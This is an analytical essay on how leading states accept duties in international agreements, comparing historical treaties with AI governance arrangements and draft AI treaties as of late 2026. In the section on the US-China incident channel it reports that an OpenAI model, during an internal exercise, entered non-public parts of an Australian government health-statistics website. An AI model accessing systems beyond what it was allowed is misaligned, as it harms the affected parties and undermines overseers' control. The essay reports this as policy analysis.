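Every UN member has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and the world has stopped producing and using about 99% of the substances it originally covered. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica about 25 years later. Monitoring has also worked quite well. In 2018, researchers analysing air samples reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and it had largely stopped by 2019.

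The leaders were unusually willing to be bound, though. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion by 2075 and bring it benefits of roughly $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had cut CFCs without other countries, the estimated benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. DuPont, the largest producer, also expected to sell substitutes, and it supported international limits before the negotiations finished. The Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to none.

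### Leaders only

Climate negotiators also started with the rich countries, but did not say when others would follow. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. The American target was a 7% cut. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. They could sell credits from projects that reduced emissions to rich countries, which could count the credits towards their own targets.

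In July 1997, months before the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, the US Senate resolved 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that set limits for rich countries unless developing countries also accepted commitments in the same period. It also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton's government signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

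The argument for exempting developing countries was good, because rich countries had caused most of the problem and the average American still emitted about seven times as much carbon dioxide as the average Chinese person. But the Senate was right that the exemption would matter. China became the largest emitter in about 2006, and companies could move production to countries without limits. The resolution required only some commitment from developing countries in the same period, not equal cuts, so a design closer to Montreal's might have met the first objection.

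It would not have met the second. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it only $12 billion in benefits. Such estimates depend heavily on how future damage is weighted, but they contrast sharply with those for CFCs.

The other leaders mostly kept their promises under the Kyoto Protocol. All 36 countries that took part to the end met their targets, although nine needed to buy credits, and eastern Europe's emissions had already fallen when Soviet-era industry collapsed. Canada's emissions were far above its target, and it withdrew in 2011. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, but it could avoid this by leaving or refusing a new target. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 50% higher in 2012 than in 1990.

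The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the division and asked every country to choose its own target, but this has not solved the participation problem. Finke notes that the United States has twice given notice to leave, and that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted their latest plans seven months after the deadline.

### Comparing the six

| Agreement | Cost to the leader | Payment to followers | Penalty for staying out | Ease of checking | Did leaders accept the duty? |
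|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Moderate; kept its rank | None, but a promise on Pacific bases | A naval race with richer countries | Easy for battleships, harder for cruisers | Yes, for about 14 years |
| Baruch Plan | Very high, but only at the end | Peaceful atomic technology | None agreed | Very hard without intrusive inspection | Offered on terms its rival refused |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Low, since Article VI sets no date | Peaceful nuclear technology | Limits on nuclear trade | Fairly good for followers; no measure for Article VI | In words; cuts came by other routes |
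| Law of the Sea, Part XI | High in 1982, low after 1994 | Technology, mining sites and revenue | Weak legal claim to a mine | Easy for large mining operations | Most did after the rewriting; the United States did not |
| Montreal Protocol | Low compared with the benefits | A fund and a ten-year delay | Loss of trade | Good, with few producers and air sampling | Yes |
| Kyoto Protocol | High by American estimates | Income from credits | None | Fairly good for carbon dioxide | Most did; the United States did not |

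Of the factors in the table, cost best explains whether the leader accepted a treaty. The United States accepted the naval ratios and the CFC limits, which it had good reasons to want anyway, and refused Kyoto and the original Part XI, which seemed to cost more than they were worth. But a leader also weighs the cost against what it expects to gain. The United States destroyed more valuable property under the naval treaty than Part XI would have taken from it for many years, but the treaty saved it the expense of an arms race.

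Payments brought followers into the Montreal Protocol but helped keep the leaders out of Part XI of the Law of the Sea Convention. The ozone fund paid for a change the donors wanted, and they shared control over how the money was spent. Part XI would have made companies support a rival under rules their governments could not block. In the 1940s, the United States likewise refused an open-ended commitment to debtors and later gave aid on terms it controlled. It would therefore be easier to get AI leaders to accept a duty to pay for safety testing abroad than a duty to hand over training methods.

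Only the Montreal Protocol's own terms made staying out expensive from the start. Its trade measures mainly targeted countries that might have become havens for CFC producers, since the United States and Europe had already agreed to join. The protocol is therefore good evidence that trade measures can bring in followers, but weak evidence that they can force a reluctant leader to join. Kyoto's penalty applied only to members, so it gave a country struggling to comply another reason to leave.

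Easy checking seems to help an agreement last, but it has not been enough to create one. Kyoto's members could estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions fairly accurately from the fuel it burned, and the United States still refused to ratify the treaty. Difficult checking, however, can be enough to prevent an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection scheme could have told the Americans enough about Soviet nuclear work without seeming an existential threat to the Soviet Union. AI inspections could raise the same problem if they exposed a company's methods.

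### What six cases cannot prove

Six treaties are too few to separate the effects of these four features. If each feature is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and six treaties can cover at most six. The Montreal Protocol combined a low net cost, generous payments, a trade penalty and good checking. It may have succeeded because of all four, or because the low net cost made the others easy to agree on.

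The choice of cases also matters, because all six are well known and three are standard examples of failure or unfairness. A different six might include the treaties that ended atmospheric nuclear testing or banned biological weapons, and would look more encouraging in some respects. The strongest parties also help to write most treaties, so an agreement that they join and obey may have required little that they would not have done anyway.

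The United States was among the leaders in all six cases, and its constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. The outcomes may therefore reflect American politics more than the behavior of leaders in general. The cases offer very little evidence on how China would behave as a leader, because China was a follower, or at most a minor power, when governments negotiated each agreement.

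Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear negotiations could mislead because they are a single case, and one large shock could have changed the outcome. They think how officials formed their beliefs and made decisions is better evidence than the final result. They also note that governments controlled atomic research in the 1940s, whereas private companies lead in AI, and that outsiders can detect nuclear tests and missiles more easily than advances in software. Extra nuclear weapons also add little once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful, so an AI leader might find it harder to decide it has enough.

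## What do AI arrangements in force ask of the leaders?

No treaty limits the size or capability of the AI models that leading states or their companies may build. The leading companies have some legal duties, but these come from domestic law or from the conditions for selling in a large market. The table lists the main arrangements as of early December 2026, including some not yet in effect.

| Arrangement | Who has to comply | Kind of duty | Penalty |
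|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls | Sellers of advanced chips, and through them the Chinese companies that want chips | Restraint, aimed at followers | Prison, fines, loss of export rights |
| EU AI Act | Companies offering the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | Disclosure and reduction of risks | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Disclosure | Fines, up to $1 million per violation in California |
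| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Protection of rights, mainly where governments use AI | None |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Nobody | None; advice and discussion | None |
| US-China incident channel | Both governments | Disclosure of serious incidents | None announced |

### Chip controls

The strictest of these rules restrain China, a follower. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export its most advanced AI chips to China, and has usually refused them. The law applies to sellers such as Nvidia, but its aim is to limit what Chinese companies can train. Anyone who wilfully breaks it can go to prison for up to 20 years. China never agreed to this and gets nothing in return, whereas the states that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty at least got help with nuclear energy.

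In January 2025, President Biden's outgoing administration tried to extend the licensing system to most of the world through its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule also covered the weights of certain models, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so it would have restrained some leading American developers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), President Trump's administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it, including the control on weights, in November 2026.

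The Trump administration also loosened the controls on China. In 2025 it let Nvidia resume sales of a weaker chip, the H20, and in December Trump said he would allow the more powerful H200 in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. Under a rule of January 2026, a seller could ship China no more than half as many units of such a chip as it sold to American customers. Like the naval ratios of 1922, this rule lets the follower grow only in proportion to the leader, though China, unlike Japan, did not negotiate its ratio.

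The loosening may have changed less than either side expected. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence and that Chinese companies had ordered few while they tried to develop their own. Bessent had a reason to play down the sales, since critics in Congress thought they helped a rival.

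Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap, and it took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

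"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips would take about a year to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, and more than 50 years to match the run that produced Grok 4. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to run models or train modest ones, but not enough to reach the frontier. Spreading a large run across several sites would help little, because the rule counts linked data centres together.

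Morrison Foerster adds that exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless the buyer or user is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The government is taking comments until January 2027, so the details could change.

Enforcement has been slow. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that in 2024 American officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent complained in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to the company. Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. The House of Representatives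 has passed a bill to extend the export control law to remote access, and bills in the Senate would let Congress review chip licences and require the government to track where chips go.

A leading state can easily adopt controls of this kind, because it needs nobody else's agreement and can relax them whenever it wants something else. But this also makes them a weak basis for cooperation. China cannot get the controls lifted by accepting limits on its own models, because the United States has never offered that exchange.

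### Access to the European market

The EU has few frontier developers but about 450 million consumers, and its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act places the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

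These duties began on 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce the duties with fines began on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine for a company with worldwide revenue of €50 billion would be €1.5 billion. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which is the closest any foreign authority can come to imposing a duty of restraint on a leading American developer.

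The threshold is a fiftieth of the compute used for Grok 4. If compute grows fivefold a year, a company could be almost two and a half years behind Grok 4 in compute and still exceed the threshold. The EU's rule therefore covers many followers as well as the leaders. It can also miss an efficient follower. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which came close to the frontier at the end of 2024, with only about 3×10^24 FLOP. But the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model just as capable.

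A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Developers that sign it commit to deciding in advance what level of risk they would accept and not proceeding if a model exceeds it. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of it. A company that refuses the Code is still subject to the Act and has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

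The United States never consented to these rules. American companies comply because they want to sell in Europe, and they would have the same reason if their government openly opposed the Act. But the pressure from market access is limited, because a company can keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with models that could interpret images. The Act also largely exempts models that a company uses only internally, and companies keep their most capable models in-house for the first months.

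European governments have become less eager to use this power. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) attribute the EU's shift from safety towards competitiveness to pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and worries about growth. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone parts of the Act, but it left the duties for the most capable models largely alone.

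### Three American states

California, unlike the EU, can regulate most of the leading American developers where they work. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, came into force in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and imposes its fullest duties on those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A growing company can therefore train a very large model and avoid the fullest duties until the year after its revenue passes $500 million.

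A large developer in California must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also summarize for the state its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, so the law covers some systems that the European one does not. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

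New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. An audit could be a much stronger duty than publishing a plan, because someone outside the company checks whether it did what it promised.

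The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. Like Keynes's 1% charge on creditors, the fine mainly signals disapproval. A company may care more about the lawsuit and the publicity.

Earlier versions of these laws would have restrained the leaders more directly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After heavy lobbying by the industry, the final law dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Both states ended up enacting laws that require disclosure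 instead.

The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that aimed to stop states from regulating AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would need Congress or the courts to override one.

China also regulates its leading companies at home. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must assess the security of a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, and register its algorithm, before offering the service to the public in China. These rules focus more on a model's output than on its capabilities. But both leading states already have companies that must answer to an outside body before or after a release. Neither state has accepted a duty to the other or to the rest of the world.

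### International bodies without penalties

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, wrote the first legally binding treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention requires parties to make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it in September 2024, but China did not. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council members, and it had not reached that number at the beginning of 2026.

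Ratification would require little of a leading state. The convention applies fully to public authorities, but each party can choose how to address private companies, including frontier developers. It exempts national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security. It also excludes most research and development. The parties report to one another, and the only penalty for a state that does badly is criticism.

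The United Nations has set up two bodies with even less authority over states. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, with no more than two from any country, to summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks. The Assembly also created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first meeting scheduled for July 2026 in Geneva. The panel cannot tell governments what to do and does not cover military AI. The United States nevertheless voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. Paraguay was the only other country to vote against, while 117 voted in favour.

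China, the other leading state, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and launched it a year later, with Shanghai as the intended headquarters. Premier Li Qiang had warned that AI might become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China presented the plan as a way to coordinate rules and help developing countries gain access to AI, rather than to limit what anyone at the frontier could train. China has a good case that the followers need such help, though it also stands to gain customers for Chinese models and chips. The United States is very unlikely to accept duties from an organisation that its main rival founded.

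At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Seoul summit the following year, 16 companies promised to define intolerable risks and, as a last resort, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below that level. This is a real duty of restraint, and the signatories included leading American companies and one Chinese company, Zhipu. But each company sets its own limit and judges whether it has crossed it.

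Later summits moved away from safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the 2025 Paris statement. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, which was voluntary and put more emphasis on spreading AI's benefits.

### The diplomacy of 2026

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to start new talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May. Diplomats from the two countries had met once on the subject, in Geneva in 2024, without much result. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials think talks would give Washington useful insight into China's advances and weaknesses. China could learn about the United States in the same way, so this argument appeals most to a government that thinks it knows less than its rival.

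In September, the companies themselves pressed for something stronger. Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company was also slowing down. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Altman wrote that no amount of competitive pressure from other American companies should justify recklessness. But Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. Both men also briefed the UN Security Council that month. The two leading companies were thus restraining themselves to some degree before any government required it, but they controlled how much and for how long.

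On 19 and 20 September, American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in preparation for Xi's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. At the end of the visit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

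The two governments described the agreement slightly differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised another exchange "by November". The Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue" and promised one "in November". *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, called the November meeting the "next round", so the September talks evidently counted as the first.

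The incident channel would place the same duty of disclosure on both leading states, but so far it has very little content. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

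OpenAI has disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. It is hard to say whether the incident would be serious enough for an alert. Even if it were, the alert would go to Beijing, and Australia, the country affected, is not part of the arrangement.

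Days after the summit, Trump ruled out closer cooperation with China. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that he had instead announced a voluntary accord to address concerns about AI, signed by the leaders of six major American technology companies. Such an accord can be useful, and can be much quicker to reach than a law. But a company that breaks the accord breaks no law, and China gets no promise from it that American companies will do anything.

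Chinese commentators were still hoping for more from the November round. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the two sides could agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents each had to report and how quickly, and what would follow if one failed to report. Consequences for not reporting would make this a much stronger duty than the one announced in September. The post, which cites people close to the Chinese negotiators, also called for other countries to have a voice and suggested that California might cooperate with China before the federal government did.

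Bessent's agenda only partly overlapped with this. In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. EconoTimes observed that China's public summary of the September agreement mentioned neither subject.

There is no public sign that a separate November round took place. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, and the ministry referred the question to another department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 17 November the two governments still had not announced a date. A week later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, described the next dialogue as planned for November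 and proposed that it turn to what developers must do before they release a system. The governments may have treated the presidents' meeting as the promised exchange, or officials may have met privately.

That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American chip rule. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is also a change from February 2026, when the United States and China declined to sign a nonbinding declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain.

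The scope of the agreement is uncertain. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and later of "major" military actions and operations. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would violate the broad version but probably not the narrow one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Compliance would be very difficult to check, because an inspector examining a weapon after a strike could not easily tell whether an officer or the weapon's software had chosen the target.

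This is still the only limit on the use of AI that the two leading states accepted together in 2026. They may have been able to agree on it because they gave up little. Most commanders want to keep control of their own weapons, and under the understanding both countries can still build whatever models they like. Bessent said it had nothing to do with their competition, and in the same interview he called for American companies to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

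### Why leading states have agreed to so little

The usual explanation is rivalry. Wilkinson and colleagues think both governments see advanced AI as a prize that could give the winner an advantage no rival could match. ABC News quotes Trump as saying in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's value for global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

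Rivalry cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States and the Soviet Union were at least as hostile and still limited their nuclear missiles. They could count each other's missile silos from satellites. Distrust is harder to overcome in AI, where the important facts are inside data centres. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. American companies would probably object just as strongly to Chinese inspectors. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but even he expects distrust to be an obstacle.

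The power of companies also matters. Wilkinson and colleagues note that private companies control most of the data on what AI can do and how it fails, so governments depend on them for much of what they know about the technology they would be negotiating over. The history of the California and New York laws is good evidence that the industry can weaken domestic rules, but it is less clear that companies blocked an international one. In September, two of the most important companies were asking for a slower pace and complained that rivals might not join them.

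US policy under Trump has added another obstacle, but it has probably affected the tone of the diplomacy more than the results. His government has tried to shield the industry from regulation, voted against the UN panel and told the public that leadership matters more than new guardrails. A different president might well have behaved differently at the United Nations, but the outcome has been much the same under two very different American governments. Biden's government signed the Council of Europe convention and supported the early summits, yet it never proposed a binding international limit on American frontier models either. China supports a larger role for the United Nations and has not offered such a limit on its own models.

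The followers have also put less pressure on the leaders than the Bretton Woods comparison would suggest. In that case, debtor countries wanted creditors to change their behaviour. Wilkinson and colleagues find that many developing countries put access to chips, data and computing power ahead of regulation, and that anxiety about being left behind has made middle powers less interested in strict rules. A government that hopes to obtain American or Chinese technology has little reason to begin by demanding that the supplier slow down.

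### Whether it will take a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that better summits and clearer principles cannot overcome these obstacles, and that rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis, such as failing AI freezing the financial system, an autonomous weapon killing people by mistake, or a model escaping its developers' control. Such a disaster would give governments less time to object and make inaction look worse than cooperation. The paper's examples include the Chernobyl accident of 1986, which led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to stricter rules for banks. The paper recommends that governments prepare treaty texts, agree on unacceptable risks and give their AI safety institutes powers to act before a crisis happens.

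These examples show that crises made leading states accept some duties quickly, but mostly the kinds of duty that AI leaders already accept in part. Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others of an accident whose radiation might cross its borders. This is a duty of disclosure, and it is optional for accidents with nuclear weapons, where the strongest states had most to hide. The bank rules that followed the financial crisis are not legally binding between countries, and each government decides how to put them into its own law.

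A crisis can also make cooperation harder. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. Christopher LaRoche, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, argues that without shared criteria for alerts, one country could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack. The United States and China would then be negotiating over blame when they most needed to share information. The worst accidents people fear from advanced AI might leave nobody able to negotiate.

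Not every binding rule has needed a disaster. The EU adopted its AI Act and California adopted SB 53 without one, and both laws apply to leading companies today. Rich countries agreed to limit CFCs before the expected skin cancers appeared, though scientists had already found the hole in the ozone layer. The Chatham House argument is more convincing about the harder duties, those that would make the United States and China stop something they want to do. Chatham House's advice to prepare treaty texts early is sound in either case, because governments responding to an accident would have only days or weeks to decide who must stop training and who may continue.

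## How would proposed AI treaties divide the duties?

Researchers have already drafted texts that governments could take up after such an accident. Most begin with a threshold for training compute. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Even the highest of these, which is also the EU's threshold, would cover many followers as well as the leaders. The division of duties therefore depends on what developers above the threshold must do and which governments can change the rules.

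### The same ceiling for everyone

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, contains one of the most detailed draft treaties. The treaty would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer would also have to show its training code and data to the treaty's technical body and use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

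The ceiling is a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4, so the leading companies would have to make their training runs far smaller. They could still run and sell their existing models. The MIRI researchers estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Under the treaty, owners could keep using these models and train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP, but nobody could train a new one with more than 10^24 FLOP.

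Followers could not catch up by finding better methods either, because the treaty also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. They would not gain access to a leader's models unless the owner agreed. A leading company would lose most of its prospects for improvement, but it would no longer face the threat of a new competitor. A state without frontier models would give up little that it has now, but it would lose nearly all hope of building its own. Open-weight models would soften this disadvantage, since anyone with suitable chips could keep using them.

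Disclosure duties would fall most heavily on the United States, which has most of the world's AI chips. Within 120 days, each member would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to perform 10^24, so someone with a smaller cluster could not easily break the ban.

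The leading states would also control the treaty. Its Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Amendments would bind every member as soon as the Council agreed on them, while other governments could only make recommendations. The United States refused the original seabed mining rules partly because other countries could have amended them without its consent. To join the treaty under this draft, almost every other country would have to accept being bound by amendments made without its consent.

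Surprise inspections would also need the Council's agreement, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the strongest states lighter duties than the rest, whereas the MIRI draft gives all states the same duties but gives the strongest nearly all the power to change them. The MIRI researchers reply that this reflects who already holds power over AI, that a small council can act quickly, and that it could admit more members later. This explains why the two leading states might sign, but it gives other governments less reason to, apart from their fear of superintelligence and their wish to keep buying AI chips, which members could sell to non-members only in exceptional cases.

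The ban on research is perhaps the most controversial part. The MIRI researchers defend it with an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After a little over four years at that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 10^22, and a developer could train it without telling anyone. A compute ceiling without limits on research would therefore soon fail, unless governments kept lowering it until it covered ordinary computers.

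A newer difficulty is that leaders might use their existing models to do some of this research. The MIRI researchers thought that the models of August 2025 were probably not capable enough to matter much. That is harder to assume now that OpenAI, according to The Decoder, lists building "an automated AI researcher" among its main goals. If existing models could speed up AI research substantially, the right to keep using them would be worth far more to a leader. The MIRI researchers accept that governments would then have to control how companies use models as well as how they train them, which would require more intrusive monitoring.

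They also concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept such a treaty. They suggest starting with a joint declaration in which both countries promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure.

### A pause only if the tests go badly

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would let developers continue unless a model looked too dangerous. It gives no figure for its compute threshold, leaving AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, to choose and revise one. Developers of models above the threshold would have to let the institutes examine the models' inner workings at intervals during development, and accept audits of their own security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the developer pause.

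The treaty would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones. It would need both the United States and China, and unlike some earlier drafts, it would not exempt an international laboratory. Tolga Bilge's draft allowed only a joint laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP and capped all training at 2.5×10^25 FLOP.

A leading company would usually have to pause first, because its models would be the first to show dangerous new abilities. A follower could continue until its own model showed the same abilities. If the problem took a year to solve, a follower four months behind would catch up and then have to pause too. The leader would therefore lose its advantage in any long pause, though not in a short one.

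This design depends on tests that do not yet work well. Britain's institute has said that such tests cannot certify a model as safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably harmless, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer difficult biology questions without being able to help a beginner make a weapon.

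They respond that the institutes could require a safety case, in which the developer presents evidence that the risk is below an agreed level. Nuclear regulators make similar demands. Security audits and reporting by cloud computing companies depend less on new science, so governments could begin with those in the meantime.

The proposal is somewhat unclear about who bears the burden of proof. One sentence requires the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, while the next requires a pause if they determine that it does. A model that nobody fully understands would fail the first standard but pass the second. Most frontier models fit that description, so the choice of standard could decide whether the treaty restrains the leaders at all.

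The MIRI researchers reject waiting for a bad result, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and by the time a test reveals it, the model will already exist. Testing during training reduces this problem, but whether that is enough depends on how much a model can change between tests.

The leading states might also end up assessing their own models. Scholefield and colleagues report that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. American officials would then examine American models, and other governments would have to trust the results. China has no official national institute, although researchers have identified five Chinese organisations that together do similar work. The proposal includes no procedure for settling disagreements between institutes. Each government would be responsible for enforcing a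 pause at home, so a leading state could block one by failing to act.

### Chips in exchange for rules

The next approach uses the supply of chips to spread domestic regulation. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) starts with national laws that apply above about 10^26 FLOP, a threshold he expects governments to raise. Companies would have to report large training runs in advance and might eventually need permission for them. An International AI Agency would set common standards and check that members followed them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the newest chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant.

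Belfield's threshold is much higher than those in most treaty drafts, and he expects international rules to apply to only five to ten of the largest companies. On paper, the leading developers would accept limits that are subject to inspection. A regulator could refuse a training run it thought too risky, and the agency could monitor data centres in the United States as well as elsewhere.

In practice, the plan would probably do more to police others. An American regulator would decide whether to stop an American training run. The agency's inspections would come in the last of five phases, and Belfield calls them a long-term goal. They would cover only the largest clusters, and inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips for tampering with the monitoring equipment.

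The penalty would also work better against countries that import chips than against the United States, whose companies design most of them. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea run essential parts of the supply chain and could in theory deny American companies access to them. But Belfield notes, in a discussion of a different dispute, that the East Asian allies rely on the United States to defend them against China.

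China would probably be outside the agency. Belfield sees an advantage in including every state with frontier developers, since none could then undercut the others on safety. But he expects rivalry, espionage and China's objections to the export controls to keep China out. China would then face the chip restrictions without a say in the standards.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a similar bargain led by the United States and its allies. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI widely and work together to stop non-members from undercutting them. The first two promises would bind the leading states, but each government would again supervise its own companies. Only the third would have members control what others do, and it applies to non-members.

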